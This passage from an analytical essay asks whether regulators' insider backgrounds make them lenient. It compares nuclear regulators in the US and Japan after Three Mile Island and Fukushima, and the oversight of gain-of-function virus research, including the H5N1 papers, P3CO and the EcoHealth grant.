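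The faults are better documented than the explanation for them. Of the commission's twelve findings about the NRC, only the first is chiefly about promotion. Several of the others describe an agency whose offices did not talk to each other and whose commissioners were unsure what their job was. Reviewers also examined equipment strictly only if it counted as "safety-related", and the way that label was applied looks more like confusion than favouritism. The valve that stuck open did not count as safety-related because a second valve behind it could block the leak, and the second valve did not count because the first was in front of it.

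Sympathy for the industry also does not easily explain why the NRC neglected the role of operators. Its inspectors concentrated on mechanical failures and paid little attention to what people had done, and no office studied how people and machinery interacted. Classifying the Davis-Besse incident as a valve malfunction spared the utility's operators, but it reflected badly on the company that made the valve. A simpler explanation is that engineers look for engineering problems. The 1972 hearings had also been about whether equipment would work, and the AEC and the industry had assumed that the most likely cause of a serious leak was a large broken pipe. Shared training can narrow what overseers look for, even when they are strict.

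The Kemeny Commission nevertheless wanted different people as well as a different structure. It recommended replacing the five commissioners with a single administrator from outside the NRC, who would be free to bring in "new blood" and so change attitudes. The NRC kept its commissioners but still corrected many of the faults. It set up an office to study operating data, tightened operator training and stationed at least two inspectors at each site. These changes show that the agency could become stricter without outsiders rebuilding it first, but not that attitudes were irrelevant, because the shock of the accident may have changed those too.

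### Fukushima

Japan's parliament set up its Fukushima inquiry by law in 2011, as the country's first independent parliamentary investigation. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident*, the ten members were two doctors, a seismologist, a chemist, two lawyers, a diplomat, a businessperson, a journalist and a local resident. In about six months, the inquiry conducted roughly 900 hours of interviews and hearings with more than 1,000 people, questioned 38 key figures in public, and received survey responses from more than 10,000 evacuees and 2,400 plant workers.

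The inquiry concluded that the relationship between NISA and the plant's operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), amounted to regulatory capture. Kurokawa and Ninomiya explain the reasoning, although Kurokawa chaired the inquiry and so had an interest in defending its conclusions. TEPCO opposed new safety rules because it feared they would disrupt its operations and weaken its position in lawsuits. It lobbied the regulators and the government through the electricity companies' trade federation, and the regulators often gave way.

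NISA knew that the plant needed strengthening against earthquakes but tacitly consented to TEPCO's delay. When Japan revised its earthquake guidelines in 2006, NISA asked operators to reassess their existing plants, but it had no legal power to make them meet the new standard. TEPCO's interim reports in 2009 showed that four of the reactors had extremely limited seismic protection. The company then privately moved the deadline for its final report from June 2009 to January 2016.

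NISA also let operators choose whether to prepare for severe accidents, and the Nuclear Safety Commission's guidelines did not cover a long loss of power at a plant. TEPCO's emergency manual had no instructions for such a loss. According to Kurokawa and Ninomiya, a loss of power was the first step towards the disaster at Fukushima.

American regulators had the power to backfit but seldom used it, while Japanese regulators lacked that power. Part of what looks like leniency in Japan was therefore a gap in the law. The gap cannot explain all of it, because NISA could have objected to a delay of more than six years without new powers, and neither the regulators nor the ministries had tried hard enough to close the gap. Within about two years of the accident, the government made backfitting compulsory.

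The parliamentary inquiry was one of four investigations. The cabinet, a private foundation and TEPCO itself commissioned the others, and each sponsor suspected the rest of bias. *Lessons From Fukushima* (2013), a comparison of the four reports, finds some signs of bias but broad agreement on the fundamental problems, so the parliamentary inquiry is unlikely to have invented them. However, the reports could agree on the problems without agreeing that capture caused them, and all four teams worked with hindsight.

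The English version of the parliamentary report also attracted attention because its chairman traced the disaster to features of Japanese culture such as "reflexive obedience". As *Lessons From Fukushima* notes, the Japanese version of his message was vaguer and did not directly mention culture, and the message did not necessarily reflect the other members' views. The cultural explanation is weak in any case, because similar failures have happened outside Japan. In 1978 an American inspector spent months trying and failing to get his superiors to take a warning seriously.

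### Other explanations for the leniency

Insiders repeatedly disagreed with one another, whereas they should usually have agreed if a nuclear background made people lenient. The safeguards committee questioned the Fermi reactor that the AEC's staff supported, Oak Ridge scientists criticised criteria that Shaw defended, and an NRC inspector pursued a danger that his own office ignored. The dissenters' jobs were mostly to study or inspect reactors, while many of those who overruled them also had to keep a programme moving. People's current responsibilities therefore seem to predict their views better than their training does. Lauben and Rosen are partial exceptions, since they took the sceptics' side while working for the regulatory staff.

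The AEC's statutory duty to promote nuclear power is a plausible cause of its leniency, and Vance's concern about delaying the programme fits that explanation well. But the duty had ended four years before Three Mile Island. The Kemeny Commission inferred that the staff had kept the old attitude. Alternatively, Washington may still have been pressing for quick licensing. President Nixon had asked for a separate agency during the energy crisis partly because it could concentrate on licensing and presumably speed it up. An outsider appointed to run the NRC would have faced much the same pressure.

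Outsiders would also have depended on the industry for information. The NRC relied heavily on the companies' own records, and the principal inspector for the damaged reactor had completed an inspection shortly before the accident without physically examining any equipment. Companies had a financial reason not to report problems that might lead to stricter rules. By the time of the full safety review, companies had often spent or committed hundreds of millions of dollars on construction, which made any reviewer reluctant to order major changes.

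The AEC had also been short of staff. Between 1965 and 1970 its regulatory workforce grew by about 50 per cent, while its licensing and inspection caseload grew by about 600 per cent. An overloaded agency tends to accept what applicants tell it and postpone hard questions, whether or not its officials like the applicants.

In Japan, the most obvious alternative cause is that NISA sat under a ministry that promoted nuclear power. NISA's officials would have had reason to avoid a fight with the utilities even if none of them had come from a promotional agency. TEPCO lobbied so hard because it feared lawsuits, presumably ones in which opponents could cite a new requirement as proof that the existing plant was unsafe. That fear does not explain why the regulators gave in. The Japanese evidence fits Stigler's account of organised political influence at least as well as it fits Kwak's account of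 friendship and shared identity.

The AEC's treatment of routine radiation is the best evidence that insiders could be strict when circumstances favoured it. In 1969 John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, two scientists at an AEC-funded laboratory, claimed that the permitted exposure could cause thousands of cancers a year if the whole population received it. Most radiation experts sided with the AEC. Yet in June 1971, the same month as the weak cooling criteria, the AEC proposed design objectives that would cut permissible releases by a factor of about 100. The industry and radiation-protection professionals protested.

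The stricter radiation limits would have cost most plants little. In 1968 most of them released less than 1 per cent of the permitted radioactivity in gases and less than 3 per cent in liquids, so they already met the new objectives or came close. Walker and Wellock say that the AEC tightened these limits partly to reassure the public and undercut its critics. The agency was lenient on cooling, where the danger was obscure and much stricter criteria could have forced plants to run at lower power or undergo major alterations. Its officials had the same background in both cases, but its strictness varied with public alarm and the expense of compliance.

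The regulators' backgrounds may still have mattered. Reducing fines to spare utilities hardship looks like sympathy, and shared training probably helps explain why so many engineers overlooked the people in the control room. But the inquiries could not separate these influences from promotional duties, political pressure and dependence on the industry, because all of them were present at once.

The Kemeny and Fukushima inquiries have the usual selection bias of accident inquiries, which examine regulators whose plants have failed. The two early American disputes came to light differently, through a careless remark in Congress and the persistence of a few critics. The NRC's faults affected plants across the country, but most of these ran without a serious accident, and nobody held a comparable inquiry into them. Walker and Wellock, writing as the NRC's own historians, complain that the controversies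 also obscured the requirements that the AEC's staff had imposed against the industry's wishes.

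## Nuclear regulators compared by background and over time

Comparing regulators with different backgrounds, or the same regulators before and after a change in rules, can separate the effect of their backgrounds from that of their duties. The United States has good records of its commissioners' careers but no measure of their performance. Japan ran something like an experiment in 2012, when it moved most of its nuclear regulators into a new agency.

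### Where the NRC's commissioners came from

Most NRC commissioners had not worked for the nuclear industry before they were appointed, although critics often assume that nuclear regulators have. Geiger (2026), in *The transformation of the NRC*, an article for the American Nuclear Society's magazine, classified the earlier careers of all 42 people who had served as commissioners by August 2026. Technical education was the only characteristic that most of them shared.

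| Background before joining | All 42 commissioners | The five now serving |
|---|---|---|
| Technical education | 74% | 3 |
| Federal political experience | 45% | 3 |
| Nuclear industry | 19% | 3 |
| Naval reactor programme | 17% | 3 |
| Reactor safeguards committee | 12% | None |
| National laboratory | 7% | None |

The article's text gives the industry figure as 21 per cent instead of 19, a difference of one person. Nine people seems more likely than eight, because ANS found about six among the first 38 commissioners, and three of the four who have joined since had worked in the industry. But the categories also seem to have changed between the two counts. The number of former university teachers fell from about twelve to ten while the number of commissioners rose, so someone must have reclassified a few of them. Small differences in these figures are therefore not very reliable.

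The "industry" category also leaves out many insiders. Four of the first five commissioners had experience at the AEC. A former naval reactor instructor may have spent years among people who believed in nuclear power without ever working for a utility. The groups overlap, so adding the percentages would not give the total share of insiders.

ANS cited its 16 per cent figure to answer the complaint that the NRC is too close to the industry. By the same reasoning, the complaint should be more credible now. Matthew Marzano operated a reactor at the Braidwood plant in Illinois, Ho Nieh was vice president of regulatory affairs at the utility Southern Nuclear, and Douglas Weaver held the same title at two reactor suppliers, Holtec and Westinghouse.

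However, the reasoning is weak in both directions. Commissioners set policy and make the biggest decisions, but the count leaves out the thousands of staff who read the applications and inspect the plants. Geiger adds that nobody has linked any of these backgrounds to better or worse performance.

The clearest trend is toward commissioners with political experience. Since 1996, 14 of 20 new commissioners had worked in the White House, in Congress or as political appointees, compared with roughly a fifth in the NRC's early decades. Presidents have also changed the chairman when they wanted something different from the agency. In December 1979 President Carter replaced Joseph Hendrie, who had been chairman during the Three Mile Island accident, with John Ahearne. President Reagan made Hendrie chairman again in March 1981, and observers took this as a reaction to slow licensing under Ahearne.

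### Japan's regulators before and after 2012

Japan replaced NISA with the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) in September 2012. Most of the new agency's staff came from NISA. Its first chairman, Shunichi Tanaka, was a career nuclear researcher and former vice-chairman of the commission that directed the country's nuclear development. In 2014 the NRA took in another 384 people from a defunct nuclear safety organisation, bringing its staff to around 1,000, according to The Japan Times' *NRA adds 384 staff from defunct agency* (2014).

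Some of these regulators had probably come from the industry. Japan Press Weekly's *82 men from N-plant companies hired by NISA* (2011) reported that, according to ministry documents, NISA had hired at least 82 people from plant manufacturers and power companies in its first ten years. They had worked as inspectors, safety examiners and emergency specialists.

The agency's position changed much more than its people did. The NRA is attached to the environment ministry instead of the industry ministry, and its legal status is meant to free it from any minister's supervision, as The Monkey Cage's *Post-Fukushima Nuclear Politics in Japan, Part 2* (2013) explains. The NRA could also force owners of old plants to meet new standards, which NISA could not.

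A "no-return rule" bars the agency's staff from moving to ministries that promote nuclear power, and they may not take jobs in the industry after they leave. *Do Not Undermine the Independence of Nuclear Regulation* (2026), an editorial in the Japanese Communist Party's newspaper *Shimbun Akahata*, says the government wanted to restrict only senior officials, but opposition parties insisted on including everyone. Former NISA officials therefore had the same training and friends as before, but could no longer expect to go back to work for those friends.

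The NRA was far stricter than NISA. Every reactor, including those that had run for decades, had to pass a new review before restarting. By September 2026, 15 of the 54 reactors that existed before the accident had restarted, and owners were dismantling more than 20. Koppenborg concludes in *Japan's Nuclear Disaster and the Politics of Safety Governance* that the NRA resisted capture and raised the utilities' safety costs enough to split the alliance behind nuclear power. Lawsuits by opponents of the restarts added to those costs, so the regulator was not the only obstacle.

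Much the same people were lenient at NISA and stricter afterwards, which counts against the view that a nuclear background makes regulators lenient. It is unclear which change made them stricter, because the accident, the new powers, the no-return rule and the public's distrust all came within about two years.

### Tsuruga and Hamaoka

In November 2024, the NRA rejected a restart for the first time. Japan Atomic Power had applied to run the second reactor at Tsuruga, on the Sea of Japan coast. The rules forbid important reactor buildings above a fault that could move, and the NRA decided the company had not ruled out an active fault under the reactor. The agency had already interrupted its review because the company had rewritten its descriptions of drilling samples.

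The NRA could reject the application without showing that the fault was active, because its written standard required the company to show that it was not. Someone who thinks the burden of proof should lie elsewhere could call that rule severe. This was the NRA's only rejection in twelve years, but an application can also go unapproved for a decade, as happened at Hamaoka.

Chubu Electric applied in 2014 and 2015 to restart two reactors at Hamaoka, on a coast that may face one of Japan's largest earthquakes. The company had to estimate the strongest shaking the plant might suffer. It told the NRA that it had calculated 20 sets of seismic waves under different conditions and used the set closest to the average. Its employees had actually chosen the set they wanted first, then picked 19 others that made it look average. Outside lawyers uncovered this method, which Xinhua's *Investigation confirms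 data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026) describes, and found improper practices in at least 208 of 225 suspect assessments.

A reviewer would not detect the trick by comparing the chosen wave with the other 19, because it really is near the middle. Only a record of every calculation the company ran would show that employees had selected the other 19 to put it there.

Chubu's manipulation of earthquake safety data began by about 2012, and senior managers dismissed internal warnings in 2019 and 2021, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026). A whistleblower's tip led to months of investigation, and the NRA suspended its review in December 2025. ABC News' *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data* (2026) reports that the president and chairman resigned, although investigators did not directly link either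 of them to the manipulation. Chubu decided to withdraw its restart applications but intends to apply again.

On 26 November 2026 Chubu gave the industry minister a plan to reform itself and announced penalties for seven former executives. *Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal* (2026) reports that one of them, a former head of nuclear civil engineering, is to return half of two years' salary.

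At Hamaoka, the NRA had demanding standards but reviewed misleading figures for about a decade without catching the fraud. Its strictness may have encouraged the cheating. Chubu's top managers had made an early restart a key target and harshly reprimanded the licensing team over the long review. A regulator that is hard to satisfy gives companies more reason to cheat, so it also needs better ways of detecting it.

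Campaigners had made a related complaint about another plant. *Deteriorating Nuclear Regulation* (Mitsuta, 2026), a presentation for Friends of the Earth Japan, cites a citizens' group that has gone to court over old reactors. The group says the NRA reviewed the ageing of the reactor vessel at Takahama 1 without checking the original data from the test pieces. If so, the agency relied on the operator's own analysis there too.

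### Why the NRA was strict, and whether it still is

Kurokawa and Ninomiya were much more critical than Koppenborg. In 2018 they called the reform cosmetic and argued that the structures of capture were still in place. Part of their evidence was weak, because it came from experts Kurokawa did not name, who told him that Japan's requirements remained below international standards. Their case was stronger on inspections. An IAEA team concluded in 2016 that the NRA had shown independence and transparency but that the law on inspections had hardly changed (Claims Journal, 2016). The team's leader wanted inspectors to be free to enter any plant at any time. Cosmetic reform would not have produced the Tsuruga decision, which Kurokawa and Ninomiya could not have known about.

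Others thought the NRA had gone too far. George Apostolakis, a former NRC commissioner, said in a 2020 interview that its rules were so expensive they were "killing the industry". He thought its members "had to show that they were truly independent, so they isolated themselves". Suzuki largely accepts this explanation in *Creating the "shape of this country"*, the conclusion to a ten-year review of the accident's lessons. Tanaka insisted on open meetings because he feared that the public would become suspicious if the agency talked to companies privately.

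Suzuki's main worry is that this kind of strictness could make plants less safe than they look. He compares the NRA to a teacher who sets homework. The companies complete the required list, everyone assumes the plant is safe, and nobody has much reason to look for a danger the list leaves out. He would prefer the agency to set goals and let companies propose how to meet them. That would require more conversation between regulator and industry, which the reformers of 2012 had been trying to limit. It would also require trusting what the companies say, which Hamaoka has made harder.

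If the NRA was strict because the public distrusted it, it should relax as the distrust fades. There are some signs of this. In 2019 the agency refused to give utilities more time to build the backup facilities it requires against terrorist attacks, and a reactor at Sendai had to shut down in 2020 after missing the deadline. In August 2026 the agency said the five-year limit would run from the start of operation instead of from the approval of the construction plans. That will spare a reactor at Onagawa a shutdown in December, according to RYT9's *Japan Extends Deadline for Counter-Terrorism Centres* (2026). The new deadline may be reasonable, but it is more lenient than the agency's 2019 decision. Meanwhile, public acceptance of nuclear power had grown as fuel costs rose, and the government was pressing for restarts.

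The separation between the NRA's staff and the industry is also weakening. CNIC, an anti-nuclear group, reports in *The Nuclear Regulation Authority should implement strict regulations to ensure its independence* (2026) that the number of people on loan to the NRA from private companies has increased significantly since 2012. Some come from companies that the NRA regulates and work in its licensing departments. They are barred from handling matters involving the company that sent them, and CNIC concedes that they are not a particularly high share of the agency's 1,064 staff. But they will return to the industry, which the no-return rule was supposed to stop permanent officials from doing.

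In June 2026 the governing Liberal Democratic Party proposed loosening the no-return rule, citing an IAEA recommendation to make it easier for staff to move between jobs. The NRA's chairman, Shinsuke Yamanaka, told a parliamentary committee that a change would raise concerns about the agency's independence and needed careful thought. The recommendation came from a review earlier in the year that had praised the NRA's independence. In a statement on the *Nuclear Safety Review 2026*, Japan's ambassador told the IAEA's board that the reviewers had observed "a highly independent regulator" (Kaifu, 2026).

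If Japan does loosen the rule, the change will be a useful test of whether the prospect of a job affects officials' decisions, because their training would stay the same. Softer decisions afterwards would suggest that it does, unless political pressure had also increased.

### The complaint that the NRC is too strict

American politicians now complain more that the NRC is too strict than that it is too lenient. President Trump made the best-known complaint about its strictness in May 2025, in Executive Order 14300, which directed the agency to rewrite its rules. He pointed out that the United States had authorised 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that companies later completed, but that only two of those authorised since had entered commercial operation. He blamed the NRC, which he said had tried to protect Americans from the most remote risks without enough regard for the drawbacks.

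The count reflects the companies' decisions as well as the regulator's, although the dates look bad for the NRC, which opened in 1975. Utilities stopped ordering reactors in the late 1970s, when demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected and construction had become very expensive. When they became interested again, the NRC licensed 14 large reactors between 2012 and 2018. The companies finished two, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, abandoned two in South Carolina partway through construction, and never started the other ten. China built the same Westinghouse design under its own regulator, and those reactors were also years late.

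These licences do not clear the NRC completely, because a regulator can make a plant unaffordable without refusing it. For example, a 2009 rule about aircraft impacts helped force a redesign of the building around Westinghouse's reactor. Both sides usually understate how hard it is to separate the cost of such requirements from the cost of poor management and inexperienced builders.

There is better evidence of delay. Hearings on disputed licences often took years, and the NRC now plans to finish most of them in about one. Unlike the banking agency in Kwak's example, the NRC cannot attract business by being lax, because reactor applicants have no competing agency to go to. It also charges them by the hour, which may give it a mild incentive to be slow, although its reviewers do not keep the money. Delay is costly, but it doesn't show that the NRC is strict, because a slow reviewer can still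 approve something dangerous.

Trump also objected to the NRC's model of radiation risk, in which the chance of cancer rises in proportion to the dose and no dose is completely safe. By a common estimate, one sievert adds about 5 percentage points to a person's risk of fatal cancer. One millisievert, the most that a licensed plant may normally give a member of the public in a year, would then add about one chance in 20,000, which is too small an effect for studies of people to detect reliably. The NRC turned down petitions to abandon the model in 2021 and is now reconsidering it. If the model overstates the risk, the agency has been too strict for decades, but no measured outcome at these doses would settle the matter.

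### A new mandate for the NRC

Congress had begun to change the NRC's task before Trump's order. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 directed the agency to facilitate the use of nuclear technology while continuing to protect the public. The act again requires one agency to consider both safety and growth, although the NRC, unlike the AEC, does not pay for reactor development. The executive order went further by making it national policy to quadruple the country's nuclear capacity by 2050 and telling the NRC to propose new rules within nine months and finish them within 18.

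In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner who had been chairman until January. No president had dismissed an NRC commissioner before. The Supreme Court has since affirmed, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, that presidents may remove the heads of independent agencies. Commissioners of any background now risk losing their jobs if they annoy the White House.

More than 500 of the NRC's roughly 2,800 staff left during 2025, including many of its most senior technical experts. Those who stayed have to rewrite the rules and review a growing number of applications. The AEC had a similar mismatch between staff and workload in the late 1960s.

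Nieh became chairman in January 2026. He had worked at the NRC for more than 20 years and is its first chairman to have been a resident inspector, an official stationed at a plant to monitor it daily. He has said that the agency "will not be an impediment to nuclear deployment" and that enabling nuclear power does not mean compromising on safety. His time in the industry cannot explain the agency's change of direction, because Congress and the president had set it before he joined the commission in December 2025. Politicians who wanted a faster agency may have chosen him partly because his career suited that goal.

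In March 2026 the NRC finished a new licensing framework for advanced reactors, 21 months before its legal deadline. In September it proposed a 339-page revision of its rules that would, among other things, reduce reporting of non-emergency events, allow more flexible control room staffing and change the requirements on earthquake risk (Martucci, *A 'wholesale revision' of US nuclear rules is on the table*, 2026). The changes would cover existing plants as well as new ones (ISSSource, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, 2026).

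Fewer reports would save plants time, and many reports are surely trivial. But the 1977 incident at Davis-Besse also stopped short of an emergency, and it gave the NRC its best warning of Three Mile Island. The benefit of fewer reports depends on whether the agency can tell in advance which minor events matter.

The order's 18 months ran out on 23 November 2026. Only a month earlier, the NRC had finalised what it called its first major change to reactor regulations under the order. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) reports that companies may now support their applications with test data from reactors built for the energy and war departments. They must still identify any difference between the test reactor and the commercial one that could affect safety. That condition is important because the AEC could learn little about real plants from a nine-inch model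 core.

Under a rule the NRC finalised on 30 October, hearings on objections to a licence will start soon after the NRC agrees to hold them, instead of waiting for its staff to finish their technical review. The simplest cases should take about six months, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). The standards for a licence stay the same. However, objectors may have to argue their case before they can read the staff's conclusions, whereas in 1972 the critics of the cooling criteria relied heavily on what the AEC's own experts had written.

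On 12 November the NRC announced a narrower role for the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the panel that had questioned the Fermi permit in 1956. The committee will concentrate on safety-significant issues, including reactor technologies that are "truly novel or noteworthy". Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports that the committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supports the change. The committee would presumably still review a reactor as unusual as Fermi. But the second reactor at Three Mile Island was an ordinary design, and under the narrower role the committee's 1976 advice about it would be in scope only if someone had already recognised the issue as significant.

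## Decision records of gain-of-function reviews

American reviewers of risky virus experiments have made far fewer decisions than nuclear regulators, so it is possible to follow the important ones from start to finish. Critics think many more proposals should have gone to the federal review group, and that sympathetic officials kept them away from it. Many virologists reply that very few experiments are dangerous enough to need federal review.

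### Two bird flu papers

By 2011 two teams had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, whose airways resemble those of people. Ron Fouchier led one team in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. H5N1 had killed an estimated 60 per cent of the people known to have caught it, but it did not spread easily from person to person. The US government had funded both projects through the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), part of NIH, before it asked the NSABB whether *Science* and *Nature* should publish the results.

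In December 2011 the board advised the journals to publish the general findings but withhold the details that would let someone repeat the work. Its acting chairman, Paul Keim, a geneticist who studied anthrax, had told a reporter that he could think of no other pathogen as scary as the altered virus. Several members were virologists, but the board also included a retired judge, a retired Air Force general and specialists in laboratory safety. Most members were insiders in a broad sense, because they had spent their careers in biology, but few worked on influenza.

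In February 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) brought together 22 people, mostly influenza researchers and including Fouchier and Kawaoka, and this group disagreed with the board and favoured publishing both papers in full. Its members were much closer to the research, which may explain the difference, but they had also heard new data. According to MDedge's *Controversy over H5N1 flu continues*, NIAID's director, Anthony Fauci, cited those data when he asked the board to reconsider.

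The board met on 29 and 30 March and reversed its advice. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) reports that the board voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's after more scientific review and revision. 660 CityNews' *No attempt to steer biosecurity board's decision on bird flu studies* (2012) put the second vote at 18 to six, apparently giving the total number of votes as the number in favour.

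The board approved the revised papers partly because they were clearer, and Fouchier's now explained that ferrets did not die when they caught the virus through the air. Members had also heard from influenza specialists and seen unpublished epidemiological data and security information, according to a statement from NIH. They concluded that the papers would not immediately help anyone cause harm, and that knowing the mutations could help health officials recognise a dangerous strain in the wild. CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* reports that the approval did not allow Fouchier to add anything that would let a reader build a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between mammals.

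Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist on the board, voted for Kawaoka's paper and against Fouchier's. In a leaked six-page letter to NIH, he then alleged that officials had chosen the agenda and speakers to make the board change its mind. He also objected that the influenza researchers who briefed the board did the same kind of work and had a stake in the outcome. NIH denied trying to steer the decision. CIDRAP's *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* reports the letter in detail, but Osterholm directs CIDRAP, a research centre at the University of Minnesota.

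Osterholm also complained about the choices open to the board. In December it had wanted vetted experts to be able to read the full methods. Scientific American's *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications* explains that officials effectively withdrew that option before the March meeting, leaving members to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. He thought this had merely "kicked the can down the road", because Fouchier had further results that would raise the same problem.

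The members all heard the same briefings and still split over one of the papers, so they did not just do what the speakers wanted. But a slanted agenda could have changed the result, because the board would have opposed publication if four of the twelve members who supported it had voted the other way. The missing option could have changed it too, because a member who thought the science valuable but the details risky could no longer vote for that view.

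The March decision was more lenient than the board's advice in December, but December is a weak baseline because the evidence had changed in between. Nobody is known to have misused the papers since they appeared, but this is little evidence that the board was right, because such misuse would be rare even if the board had been wrong.

The board could only influence who read about experiments that the researchers had already done. The government had no special review for such experiments before it funded them. It began creating one the day before the vote, with a policy that required agencies to review the research they supported on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*.

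### The 2014 funding pause

In October 2014, after a series of safety failures at government laboratories, the White House paused funding for experiments that researchers could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or easier to transmit between mammals. NIAID sent 18 letters to 14 institutions about work it thought the pause covered, according to the Congressional Research Service. Francis Collins, then NIH director, later said that the pause had halted 21 projects and that ten had received exceptions.

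Nearly half the projects received exceptions, which the pause allowed for work urgently needed to protect public health. Five of the ten exceptions were for research on MERS, for which researchers lacked laboratory animals that could catch the disease and be used to test treatments. The high share of exceptions therefore doesn't necessarily mean the process was lenient. The other projects waited more than three years, which is why virologists call the process slow.

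The government used the pause to work out permanent rules. In 2016 the NSABB advised that only a small subset of gain-of-function research needed extra federal oversight, namely research that could produce a pathogen both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people. The pause could apply to a project likely to increase either property. The government adopted the narrower standard in 2017, and HHS ended the pause that December, when it published the P3CO framework.

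### How a proposal reached the P3CO reviewers

Under P3CO, a proposal to NIH went through these steps:

1. Scientists in the applicant's field scored the proposal for merit and noted any biological hazards.
2. If they recommended it for funding, NIH programme staff went through a checklist of risks. The funding agency then decided whether the project was "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen.
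3. If it was, the agency referred the proposal to the HHS review group, whose members came from several disciplines and applied the framework's eight criteria.
4. The group recommended that the agency fund the project, fund it with changes or reject it, and the agency decided.

The second step mattered most, because the review group saw only the proposals that the agency referred. The people who decided which proposals to refer worked for an organisation whose job was to support research on infectious disease. Their position was a milder version of the AEC's double role, because NIH had no legal duty to promote this particular kind of experiment.

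By 2021 the review group had examined three proposals. Two came from Kawaoka and Fouchier, who wanted to continue their work on bird flu. HHS approved both in 2018, and the public learned of the approvals from a news report in 2019. The 2017 policy also applied to other departments, but according to the Congressional Research Service, HHS was the only one that created a review process or reported funding such research.

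The number of proposals that the agencies screened and decided not to refer would be useful, but it is not public. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) found that HHS tells other federal officials how many projects involve certain higher-risk pathogens, and what it did about the risks, but doesn't report this more widely. GAO recommended that HHS publish more. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed, as it had with GAO's 2023 recommendations, which it still had not carried out by December 2025.

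GAO found that the agencies' procedures for assessing risk were consistent with federal biosafety guidance. This is mildly reassuring, but GAO did not test the decisions on particular proposals, either here or in its 2023 review.

### The coronavirus grant

The best-documented case of a project that never reached the review group is a grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit that studied viruses that pass from animals to people. EcoHealth gave some of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which combined parts of different bat coronaviruses to learn which might infect human cells.

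In 2016, NIH's grant managers noticed that the funding pause then in effect might cover the next round of experiments. They sent the question to a committee of NIH scientists that decided such cases. The managers and the committee decided that the pause did not apply. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* describes the exchange from released emails. The publisher is a campaign group and a critic of NIH, but the main events are not in dispute.

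EcoHealth's president, Peter Daszak, had argued that nobody had shown the original bat virus to cause disease in people and that the combined viruses would probably be less harmful. NIH accepted this, on the condition that the researchers stop and report at once if a combined virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. The correspondence shows that Daszak had suggested a limit of this kind himself.

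The officials were therefore alert enough to raise the question, but they relied on the applicant for much of the answer and for the safeguard. Kwak would expect this when the issue is technical and the applicant is a respected colleague. But an official with no friends in virology might have done the same, since EcoHealth and its partners knew more about these viruses than almost anyone else.

People still disagree about whether the decision was correct. Some argue that the pause should have covered the work and the P3CO group should have reviewed it later. Others reply that the work did not make the virus more transmissible, because both the original and the modified viruses could infect human cells. Whether the pause applied depended on what researchers could reasonably anticipate, so a surprising result would not prove that the committee had misread the rule.

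The failure to monitor the grant is much clearer. In January 2023, the HHS inspector general published an audit of NIH and EcoHealth covering three awards worth about $8 million. It found that NIH had identified risks in the research but did not effectively monitor it or act in time. EcoHealth submitted one progress report nearly two years late, and NIH had not followed up when it did not arrive. NIH could conclude only from that report that a virus had grown beyond the agreed limit. EcoHealth disputed that it had broken the condition.

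NIH was lenient by its own written standard. It had decided that viral growth beyond a certain point was reason to stop, but it did not check whether the researchers had reached that point. The requirement to report such growth immediately was of little use, because nobody noticed that an annual report was missing. HHS was later much stricter with EcoHealth, suspending its funding in 2024 and, in January 2025, barring it from federal money for five years.

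The origin of the COVID-19 pandemic is still disputed, but it does not affect this assessment. The 2016 decision has to be judged by the rule and the evidence the committee had at the time, and the late report would be a failure of oversight in any case.

### Why there were so few referrals

Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, told a Senate hearing in 2022 that NIH had largely defeated the P3CO policy by failing to forward proposals. Gregory Koblentz, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, wants an independent agency to take over oversight. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch has objected in particular to the secrecy of the reviews. All three know the science well, and Ebright and Lipsitch have spent their careers studying bacteria or the spread of disease. As in nuclear power, many of the most persistent critics trained in a neighbouring part of the field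 and do not depend on the disputed work.

Many virologists think the restrictions already go too far. In January 2023, 156 of them published a commentary in which they defended their field's safety record and warned that more rules could delay research needed against the next pandemic. They have also complained that the reviews were slow and opaque, so both sides object to the secrecy.

Three reviews in about four years could mean that the staff were lenient, that the definition was narrow or that researchers proposed little dangerous work. Comparing how many projects different definitions covered helps to tell these explanations apart.

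| Rule | What it covered | Projects caught |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 pause | Making influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible | 21 halted, ten of them later excepted |
| P3CO, from 2017 | Enhanced pathogens likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people | Three reviewed by 2021 |
| May 2025 executive order | Any of seven changes to any infectious agent or toxin, if the consequences could be significant | More than 40 suspended and 172 more flagged |

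The figures are not strictly comparable, because they cover different periods and the last row counts individual awards. But most of the variation is too large to come from changes in how much dangerous work researchers were doing, so the definition clearly has a large effect on the figures.

The NSABB's 2023 report similarly found the P3CO definition too narrow, because a pathogen could pose a severe threat without being both highly transmissible and highly virulent. It recommended covering research on any pathogen that could become at least moderately transmissible or virulent enough to threaten the public, and ending the blanket exemptions for disease surveillance and vaccine development. The board, made up mainly of scientists, had helped to narrow the rules in 2016, when an earlier membership proposed a definition closely resembling the one it now criticised.

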